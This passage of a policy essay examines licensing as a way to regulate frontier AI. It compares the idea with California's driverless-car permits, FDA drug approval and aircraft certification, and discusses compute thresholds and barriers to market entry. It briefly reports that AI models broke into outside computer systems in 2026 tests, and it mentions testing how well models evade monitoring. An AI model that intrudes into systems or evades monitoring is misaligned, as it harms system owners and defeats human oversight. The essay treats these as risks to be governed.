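For the largest developers, Trout is right about harms of tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps a few hundred billion. At $1,000 billion, the example is the better guide even for them. Each of the four giants had a market value above that in 2025, but their net assets were far smaller, and their shares could collapse after a catastrophe. For a small start-up, the problem begins at a few billion dollars or less, and nobody could sue any developer after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

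Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap only slightly. If the company in the example took the $3 billion precaution, its insurer would save $10 million in expected payments on a $2 billion policy, or $100 million on a $20 billion policy. The insurer might still insist on cheaper precautions, and some of those could prevent larger disasters too. But it would have little financial reason to demand an expensive one, and the company would rather pay a higher premium than take it. The threat of a huge fine after the disaster would not help either, because a company that has already lost everything can't pay it.

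## What triggers the licence and whom it shuts out

A licensing authority can insist on a precaution that neither lawsuits nor insurers would make a company take. But the law first has to specify who needs a licence. A court can decide after an accident whether an activity was dangerous, but a firm has to know before it starts work whether it needs a licence, and the authority has to be able to spot firms that started without one. The trigger, the fact that makes a licence compulsory, must therefore be something that both the firm and the authority can observe in advance.

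Danger itself is rarely visible in advance, so lawmakers use a substitute, such as whether a steamboat carries passengers. A substitute can fail in three ways:

- If it is too wide, harmless projects wait for permission and officials have less time for the dangerous ones.
- If it is too narrow, dangerous projects go ahead without a licence. In a race, their developers may also overtake the licensed ones.
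- If it is easy to avoid, firms change whatever the law measures without reducing the danger.

Even a firm with nothing to hide may want to avoid the trigger. Suppose a licence costs $50 million and applies to products above a certain size. A firm that would earn an extra $40 million from a larger product will keep its product just below that size. If the smaller product is just as dangerous as the larger one, the authority loses its chance to check it.

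### Permission in stages: driverless cars

A law can draw several lines instead of one. California does this for driverless cars, for which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit:

| Permit | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Test its cars on public roads with a trained driver ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | Test them with nobody at the wheel |
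| Deployment | Offer the cars to the public |

A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The DMV's permits cover only certain roads and driving conditions, so a company may be allowed on city streets but not on freeways.

These triggers are easy to observe, since anyone can see whether a car has a driver or is on a freeway. Each stage also produces evidence for the next, while the company's cars can still do only limited harm. A newcomer can start with the least demanding permit and put off the cost of the others.

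The authority can also move a company back a stage without closing it down. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise could still test cars with drivers.

On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, from the state's freeways. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the DMV restricted both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, so Waymo could not keep running empty cars on the freeways as tests. Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it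 has fixed the problem.

Waymo pointed out that its cars hit nothing on Highway 101 and that nobody was hurt there (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It still suspended freeway trips across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had offered these trips, including Phoenix and Miami. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets.

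Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This makes the ban look harsh, but the figure is an average over many kinds of driving. It does not show how the cars behave around road workers on a freeway, which was the DMV's concern.

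If the figure is roughly right, taking every Waymo car off the road would have sent passengers back to more dangerous human drivers. The permit distinguished between types of road, so the DMV could act on one hazard and keep most of the benefit.

### Licensing AI at release and during development

AI has no stage as easy to observe as driving with nobody in the driver's seat. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers licences at two points, deployment and development. A deployment licence would let a developer release a frontier model widely after showing compliance with a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. Checking before release is useful because a penalty comes only after a breach, when people may already have misused the model or copied it beyond the developer's control.

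Anderljung and colleagues thought a deployment licence alone might be inadequate, for three reasons:

- Someone could steal or leak a model before its release, as Smith also argued.
- Developers use models internally and try them out on small groups first, so it is hard to say when deployment begins.
- A developer may never release a model at all, and may instead use it to invent things that it then sells.

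A development licence could require a company to protect its models from theft, keep a record of safety incidents and assess the risks before it starts training. The United States already licenses some research this way, such as by requiring builders of experimental aircraft to get a special certificate before test flights. Officials would also learn from the licensing process what companies were developing, so they could update their rules sooner.

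The case for a development licence has grown stronger since 2023. A licence required only for release would not have covered the 2026 tests in which several companies' models broke into outside computer systems.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the highest-risk AI, and only if other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. A licensing requirement would have burdened these companies but might also have protected them from new competitors.

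### Computing power, tested abilities or the whole company

A development licence needs a trigger that works before anyone knows what the model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, compares several possible triggers for AI regulation in general, and its points apply to licences too.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
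|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from its plans | A poor guide to ability, and hard to define |
| Tested abilities | During or after training | Too late to control training |
| Company's spending on AI research | When it sets its yearly budget | Misses dangerous models that cost little |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because computing gets cheaper, legislators amended the bill to also require that the training cost at least $100 million.

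In the same month OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. A small version, o1-mini, did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Models of this kind also become more capable when they have more time to think, with no change in their training compute. A developer can also run dozens of small models together, none of which would need a licence on its own.

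Training compute is hard to define as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat work after a training run failed. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, training may never end. Companies would have a reason to count in whatever way kept them below the licensing threshold, and officials would have to audit their methods to find out whether they had done so.

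A trigger based on tested abilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, is closer to the danger itself. But researchers disagree about how to measure many of these abilities, which are hardest to judge during training. A developer could also avoid the licence by not testing, so the law would discourage the research that officials most need. An authority could reduce this problem by making the tests compulsory, but it would then need another trigger to decide which developers must test.

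Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company rather than the model. Their example of a trigger would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would have to revise the trigger less often. It would also cover dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as employees stealing research secrets, and it would exempt most start-ups.

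A company could try to avoid this trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that few companies are large enough to try. They have no good answer to the more serious problem that dangerous abilities may spread to models that cost far less than $1 billion.

Spending also changes quickly in this industry. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of the 2026 spending may have gone to serving customers instead of research. Even so, a $1 billion trigger might have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a leading developer.

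### Anthropic's disclosure and the 10²⁶ line

The case against relying on compute became much stronger on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

*backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion that backslashN began on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards after its initial training. The commenter Vladimir Nesov also pointed out there that "most" does not mean all, so Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

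The disclosure matters for existing law because California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model by the same 10²⁶ line. SB 53 requires disclosures instead of a licence, including a report when a developer releases a frontier model. Anthropic could therefore release a Claude model below the line without that report, however capable the model was. Other states could repeat the mistake. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and treats the question of which companies to cover as still open.

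Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also called the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point and said that using it alone could miss capable models, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently, though it can't see its rivals' data.

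David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold covers too many companies. In October he warned that an Anthropic-written bill using it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

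Sacks is probably right that the threshold would catch more firms each year. Our World in Data (2026) reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer now using a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 19 months. But Kaplan's disclosure weakens the assumption that a frontier model needs nearly as much training compute as the largest model. As training methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so any fixed threshold can miss some dangerous models while catching many harmless ones.

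Outsiders also can't easily check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. About half the notable models in the database that Our World in Data uses have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude. An authority that relied on public estimates might therefore have thought the rules covered models that were legally exempt.

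OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Pretraining loss has a similar weakness. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors.

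Lawmakers could let officials revise the trigger as the technology changes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but soon go out of date. It recommends starting with principles and making most rules more specific later. That approach suits the safety standards better than the trigger, because a firm can't tell from a principle such as "dangerous AI needs a licence" whether it has to apply for one.

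A compute threshold could still work as a first filter. Developers above a fairly low line would register and test their models, and only those whose models showed dangerous abilities would need a full licence. The filter would then place little burden on developers of harmless models. The second step could be narrow. A leaked Anthropic proposal would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

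### Who can afford to apply

A trigger that covers small firms may keep them out of the market, because much of the cost of a licence does not depend on a firm's size. A $50 million licence would equal 0.5 percent of yearly sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but 50 percent for one that sells $100 million.

If F is the cost of applying, p the chance of approval and V the profit from an approved product, a firm gains on average by applying only if

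pV > F

Suppose the $50 million buys a newcomer a 50 percent chance of approval, while an established company that knows what officials expect has an 80 percent chance. To expect a profit, the newcomer needs a product worth more than $100 million, but the established company needs one worth more than only $62.5 million. Products worth between these amounts will reach the market only if an established company develops them. Delay adds to the newcomer's disadvantage, because the newcomer has to pay its staff while it waits and has no other products to sell.

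The history of drug regulation suggests this effect can be large. In 1962 Congress began requiring American drug companies to prove that a new medicine worked before they could sell it. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American companies with British ones and found that the American rules severely reduced the research productivity of smaller firms. The largest firms also became somewhat less productive, but they apparently gained more in sales from the weaker competition than they lost.

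The comparison with Britain makes it less likely that the decline happened simply because new drugs were becoming harder to find everywhere. But a count of new drugs does not show how many of the missing ones would have worked, and the law was meant to keep out ineffective drugs. Small firms can also adapt, and many biotechnology companies now discover a drug and then sell it to a larger company that can pay for the trials. This keeps small firms in research but leaves the large ones in control of which drugs reach patients.

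Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI licensing was feasible in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that a licence could burden developers with fewer resources, hold back useful safety research and strengthen a few rich companies. The government would also need a specialised agency and agreed tests, which could take years to set up. Guha and colleagues think many of these problems also affect registration, disclosure and auditing, so choosing a lighter tool would not remove them all.

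A licence that required developers to watch for misuse and correct faults after release would in effect ban open-weight models, even harmless ones. A company that runs a model on its own computers can meet this condition, but one that publishes the weights for anyone to run or change can't see who is using them or recall the copies. However, withdrawing a licence does nothing about copies already in circulation, which is a good reason to test a potentially dangerous model more thoroughly before its developer publishes the weights.

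In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that training would become too cheap for any authority to stop capable models from spreading. They also argued that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, and that if most products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. They preferred strengthening defences against misuse, for example in computer security. Their argument about cost is strongest for models well behind the frontier. A licence might still delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability, giving others time to prepare those defences.

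### Whether fewer racers would be safer

Supporters of licensing can reply that shutting out some developers is useful, because developers may race less when there are fewer of them. Gan's model supports this argument, but in Polborn's model developers can be most reckless when there are only two.

Even if Gan is right, a costly application is a poor way to slow a race. It mainly removes small firms, which are usually far behind, but leaves the close rivals that put the most pressure on the leader. The remaining companies may also expect larger profits from winning, which would give them more reason to hurry.

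Fewer competitors also means higher prices. In a standard economic model, N identical firms each decide how much to sell, and the resulting price is

(a + Nc)/(N + 1)

where a is the most that any customer would pay and c is the cost of supplying one unit. If a is $100 and c is $20, the price is about $33 with five firms and $47 with two, an increase of 40 percent. Someone who accepts Gan's estimates of catastrophe would think this a small price to pay, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny would not.

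Concentrated power may be the greater drawback. If hospitals, banks and government offices all depend on two AI companies, officials will find it hard to withdraw either one's licence, however badly it behaves. The two companies would also have more money and influence to shape the rules.

An authority can reduce these burdens by keeping the trigger high and the application cheap. A $50 million licence would cost at most 5 percent of the research budget of a company that met Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test. The share would be largest for a challenger that had just met the test, and that challenger may be the incumbents' most serious new competitor. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply. These would let a challenger enter without lowering the safety standard.

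## The proof an applicant must give: medicines

A licensing authority must decide what evidence it will accept from applicants. Governments have studied this problem most closely for medicines. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies approval regulation, the strictest form of licence, to every new drug.

### From a poisonous syrup to proof of benefit

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, recounts that the company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical found in antifreeze. More than a hundred people died before FDA inspectors recovered the last of it.

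The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

A stricter law followed in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Companies now had to show in clinical trials that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. The FDA got 180 days to decide, and companies could no longer sell a new drug just because the agency had not objected.

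Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had already refused to approve thalidomide under the old law, which required proof only of safety, so the new requirement to prove benefit did not directly address the disaster. But proof of benefit does matter for safety, because most drugs have side effects, and nobody can judge whether these are acceptable without knowing how the patient benefits.

### The gates in order

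A company developing a new drug today goes through eight stages:

1. Permission for human trials. The company studies the drug's dose and toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. It then applies to test the drug on people, and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. Phase 1. Researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate.
3. Phase 2. Up to a few hundred patients take the drug, which gives the first real evidence of whether it works.
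4. Phase 3. Hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, usually at random. The trials that are meant to settle whether the drug works are called pivotal trials.
5. Application. The company submits its trial results, the drug's chemistry and its manufacturing methods, in a file that can run to 100,000 pages.
6. Review. FDA experts examine the evidence and aim to decide within ten months, or six for a drug that promises a major advance.
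7. Label. The FDA approves the drug for particular uses and doses, with warnings about who should not take it.
8. Surveillance. Companies, doctors and patients report side effects once the drug is on sale. The FDA can then add warnings or have the drug withdrawn.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that human trials typically take five to ten years and that about 90 percent of the drugs that enter them are never approved. Yet the FDA approves around 60 percent of the applications it receives. Companies therefore abandon most failed drugs before applying, so much of the system's benefit may come from requiring companies to run trials.

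The early trials also limit the harm from a bad drug, because few people take it. But small trials miss rare side effects. If none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients can therefore rule out rates above 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take the drug, up to 2,000 of them could still suffer the side effect.

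Surveillance is meant to catch what the trials missed, but it has been hard to speed up. A 2007 law let the FDA require further studies and label changes after approval. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that a review of 560 drugs found no significant overall change in how long the FDA took to make its first safety intervention.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

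An authority that has to judge uncertain evidence will sometimes approve a drug that is harmful or useless, and sometimes reject or delay one that would have helped.

Wrongful approvals are easier to see than wrongful refusals. People harmed by an approved drug can be identified, with doctors to describe the harm and lawyers to pursue a claim, and newspapers can report which official signed the approval. A patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug appears to have died of the disease. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to ask for too much evidence.

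How much evidence is enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose a drug has an 80 percent chance of being beneficial and a 20 percent chance of killing 500 people a year. A beneficial drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it treated a deadly disease, but only 50 if it treated a milder one.

| | Deadly disease | Milder disease |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss from approving | 0.2 × 500 = 100 lives | 0.2 × 500 = 100 lives |
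| Expected yearly loss from refusing | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 lives | 0.8 × 50 = 40 lives |
| Better decision | Approve | Refuse |

If H is the harm from a wrongful approval and B is the benefit lost by a wrongful refusal, the authority should approve the drug when its chance of being beneficial is above

H/(H + B)

This threshold is 33 percent for the deadly disease and 91 percent for the milder one.

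The authority can also ask for another trial. Suppose it would take a year and settle whether the drug is bad. For the deadly disease, the delay would lead to 800 deaths on average, so the trial would be worthwhile only if a bad drug would otherwise stay on the market for more than eight years. For the milder disease, the threshold is about five months.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) made this kind of calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases, weighing the two errors using estimates of each disease's harm in the United States. By convention, a trial may have a 2.5 percent chance of making a useless drug look effective. In the working-paper version, the best figure was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, but only 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. A single standard for every disease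 is therefore too strict for some drugs and too lenient for others.

At the higher figure, more than a quarter of the useless pancreatic cancer drugs that companies tested would pass. The results depend on how heavily the model weighs side effects against deaths from the disease. But any standard involves such a judgement, and the calculation at least makes it explicit.

### What the 1962 law cost

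Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the cost of the American law requiring proof that drugs work. About 40 new drugs a year reached the market in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict that, without the law, the number would have stayed near its old level. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on prescription drugs.

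Critics replied that the decline also had other causes. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide would probably have made companies more careful under any law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, the American rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and other causes tripled it.

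The law raised the cost of developing good drugs, but it also kept out useless ones. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,000 of them ineffective.

### What user fees buy

By the 1980s the main complaint about the FDA was that it took too long to approve drugs it would eventually accept. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data is $4.6 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Application fees and yearly charges on approved drugs together give the programme a base revenue of about $1.5 billion.

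The fee is small compared with the cost of the evidence. The Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation, estimates that getting a drug approved costs more than $1.1 billion.

Companies pay the fee when they apply, so it buys them a prompt decision but not an approval. The money pays for more reviewers. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

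The fee arrangement also makes the FDA depend on the industry. In 2008 fees covered about half of what it spent on reviewing new drugs. Congress must renew the law every five years, and the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives September 2027 as the current expiry date. The FDA agrees its targets with the companies before each renewal. An official who misses a deadline puts the agency's income at risk, whereas the harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear. Fees can therefore counteract the usual bias towards caution, and may push officials too far towards haste.

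### Approvals just before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) looked for signs of haste by comparing drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. In the original results, 14 percent of the deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the others. A severe safety problem meant a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label.

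The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's records were missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more corrections could change the result considerably.

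A larger, later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), showed first that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals. The most urgent drugs have a six-month deadline. The chance that one still under review would win approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell to about a twelfth of that peak by the eighth. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak.

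Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs after approval. Those approved just before a deadline had about three times the odds of a new black box warning and about seven times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. This may be because officials ran out of time to work out the label and the risk management plan, which they usually do last.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later repeated the analysis with corrected data and adjusted for more differences between the drugs. They found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but earlier criticism of the data had been correct.

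Cohen and colleagues avoided the argument about official deadlines by studying when in the year medicines were approved. In the United States, 15 percent of approvals came in December, about twice the average for other months. Regulators in Europe and Asia had a similar December surge, although their formal deadlines differed. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. The most likely reason is that officials wanted to finish pending work before a break.

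Drugs approved in these busy periods later had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths, though they did not appear to be more novel or harder to review. The evidence is imperfect because popular drugs attract more reports and some side effects go unreported. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the lives saved when patients got good drugs sooner. If regulators are usually too cautious, even hasty approvals could do more good than harm on average.

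These studies leave little doubt that deadlines affect when officials decide. The evidence that hurried decisions are less safe is suggestive but disputed. An authority can at least avoid the worst incentive to rush by spreading out its deadlines and re-examining drugs it approved hurriedly.

### Less proof and faster trials

In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would normally require one pivotal trial with supporting evidence instead of two pivotal trials. The FDA had been allowed to accept a single trial since 1997 and already did so for most cancer drugs.

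A useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial but only about a 0.06 percent chance of passing two. The second trial also rejects some good drugs by bad luck. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial detects 90 percent of those that work:

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | One | 450 | about 12 |
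| 500 of 1,000 | Two | 405 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 of 1,000 | One | 90 | about 22 |
| 100 of 1,000 | Two | 81 | fewer than 1 |

If half the drugs work, dropping the second trial adds 45 effective drugs and about 12 useless ones. If only a tenth work, it adds 9 effective drugs and about 22 useless ones. The case for a single trial therefore depends on what share of the drugs entering trials work. Prasad and Makary argue that scientists now understand how most drugs act and no longer test near-random substances. They also point out that two badly designed trials can be worse than one good one. A second trial still guards against mistakes peculiar to the first, a benefit that the figures above leave out.

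*Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced its single-trial policy. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports the objection that the policy was hard to reconcile with the FDA's recent decisions to refuse drugs for lack of evidence.

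The FDA has also relaxed its requirements for treatments tailored to individual patients, for which a large trial is often impossible. Draft guidance it published that month would let applicants rely partly on a "plausible mechanism", a good biological reason to expect the treatment to work (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026).

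Other changes are meant to get drugs tested and reviewed faster. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, promising a decision within one to two months. A year later the health department published a plan to make it easier to start trials in the United States. The FDA has since begun a pilot programme to speed up permission to test drugs on people, and RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot* describes the industry's interest in it.

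The FDA is attempting this with fewer staff and no permanent commissioner. In March 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it would spare drug reviewers. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Makary resigned as commissioner in 2026 and that the White House withdrew its nominee for the post in November. Companies plan trials years ahead, so they may hesitate to rely on a new standard if the next commissioner could reverse it.

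Competition with China was an explicit reason for some of these changes but not all. *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026) presents the June plan as an answer to China, where a company can begin human trials within 18 months of discovering a drug. In November the biotechnology industry's main lobby proposed its own plan to speed up American drug development and counter China (Wu, 2026, *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech's 'global leader'*). But Prasad and Makary do not mention China in their case for the single trial. They argue that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years, and that dropping one could lower drug prices.

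### Why drug companies race through the gate

Drug companies compete fiercely to be first, because their patent terms run down while they test and the first drug of its kind often keeps a large share of the market. Yet a company can't get ahead by skipping trials, because it earns almost nothing from a drug until the FDA approves it. Its rivals face the same requirement, so it loses little ground by testing carefully.

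Foreign and American companies alike must satisfy the FDA before they can sell a drug in the United States, wherever they developed it. This requirement is similar to the minimum standard for both teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Bollyky (2026), in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, told Congress that a 2008 rule had let companies support American applications with clinical data from abroad, which helped China attract trials. Companies that moved their research to China still had to win approval in the United States.

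Competition leads companies to lobby for shorter reviews and fewer trials, and governments that fear losing an industry have a reason to agree. Companies may also rush the work that the FDA sees least clearly, such as early laboratory research. But a company that wants a weaker standard usually has to persuade officials to change it for everyone, which is slower and more public than cutting corners.

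### An FDA for AI

Several people have proposed a similar gate for frontier AI models. *Certified Safe* describes one in detail, modelled mainly on aircraft approval but with some features of drug approval. A developer would need permission before training a model above a computing threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only if it passed, and only under the conditions of its approval.

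The strongest argument for licensing AI models is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows far more about the model than officials do. Drug approval has shown that having to supply the evidence can make companies find out things they would otherwise have had little reason to learn.

Licensing AI like a drug works only if the authority has a defined product to judge. The pill sold in a pharmacy contains the same compound as the pill tested in the trial. But a developer can change an AI model after its approval, and customers can connect it to new tools or give it more time to work on a problem. The approval could require a new review after major changes, but someone would have to decide which changes were major.

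For AI, the uses are harder to define than the product. The FDA approves a drug for particular diseases, although doctors may prescribe it for others. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and its makers can't foresee most of what people will do with it. *Certified Safe* concedes that a complete list of requirements would be difficult to write, and cites Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) on this problem.

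The authority also needs tests that predict harm. A clinical trial does this fairly well because the patients resemble those who will later take the drug, and researchers can count how many recover or fall ill. AI developers can run millions of tests cheaply, but the results are of little use if real users behave differently or someone deliberately misuses the model. No one can wait for several catastrophes to happen in order to estimate their rate. Some abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow, so a test designed for one model may miss new abilities in the next.

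Three practical conditions matter as well:

- The number of applications must be manageable. *Certified Safe* expected a computing threshold to leave only a few models to examine, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that such a threshold could now miss some of the most capable ones.
- Developers must not be able to collect the prize before approval. A drug company can't profit much from an unapproved drug, but an AI company can profit from a model it never releases, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing development too.
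- The review must be fast enough to matter. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a model with only 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. A drug-style trial of five to ten years would outlast several generations of AI.

Supporters can answer that drug testing was also crude when approval began. The 1938 act required evidence of safety long before large randomised trials were routine, and the 1962 law helped make them routine. A licensing authority for AI might likewise push developers to invent better tests. But an authority that relies on a bad test can give the public false confidence, as the Treasury did when it backed the Evans safety guard for steamboats.

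*Certified Safe* calls for urgent work on better tests and clear conditions for release before approval begins. Until these exist, an authority could refuse to approve models that show specific dangers it can already test for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Passing would mean only that a model had not shown those dangers, a much weaker assurance than drug approval gives.

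## Who does the checking: aircraft

A drug company runs its own trials, but FDA officials judge the results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the judging. This saves the government money and makes use of people who know the aircraft well. But those employees may go easy on their employer, especially when a rival is ahead.

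### Why the industry asked for rules

In the early 1920s an American could buy a surplus military aeroplane and sell rides in it without a licence or an inspection. Frequent crashes put off passengers, as well as the investors and insurers that the first airlines needed. Aircraft makers and operators therefore asked for federal regulation, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The Department of Commerce then began to license pilots and aircraft and to investigate accidents.

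Federal rules helped careful companies, because they could not easily prove that they were safer than reckless ones and every crash hurt the whole industry. The rules also promised to spare them a different law in each state. Companies in a race may be less willing to ask for such rules. The aircraft industry was still trying to persuade people to fly at all, so its members had more to gain from shared minimum safety standards than from outpacing one another.

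### Three permissions

A manufacturer now needs three permissions before an airline can fly one of its aircraft:

| Permission | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design meets the safety rules |
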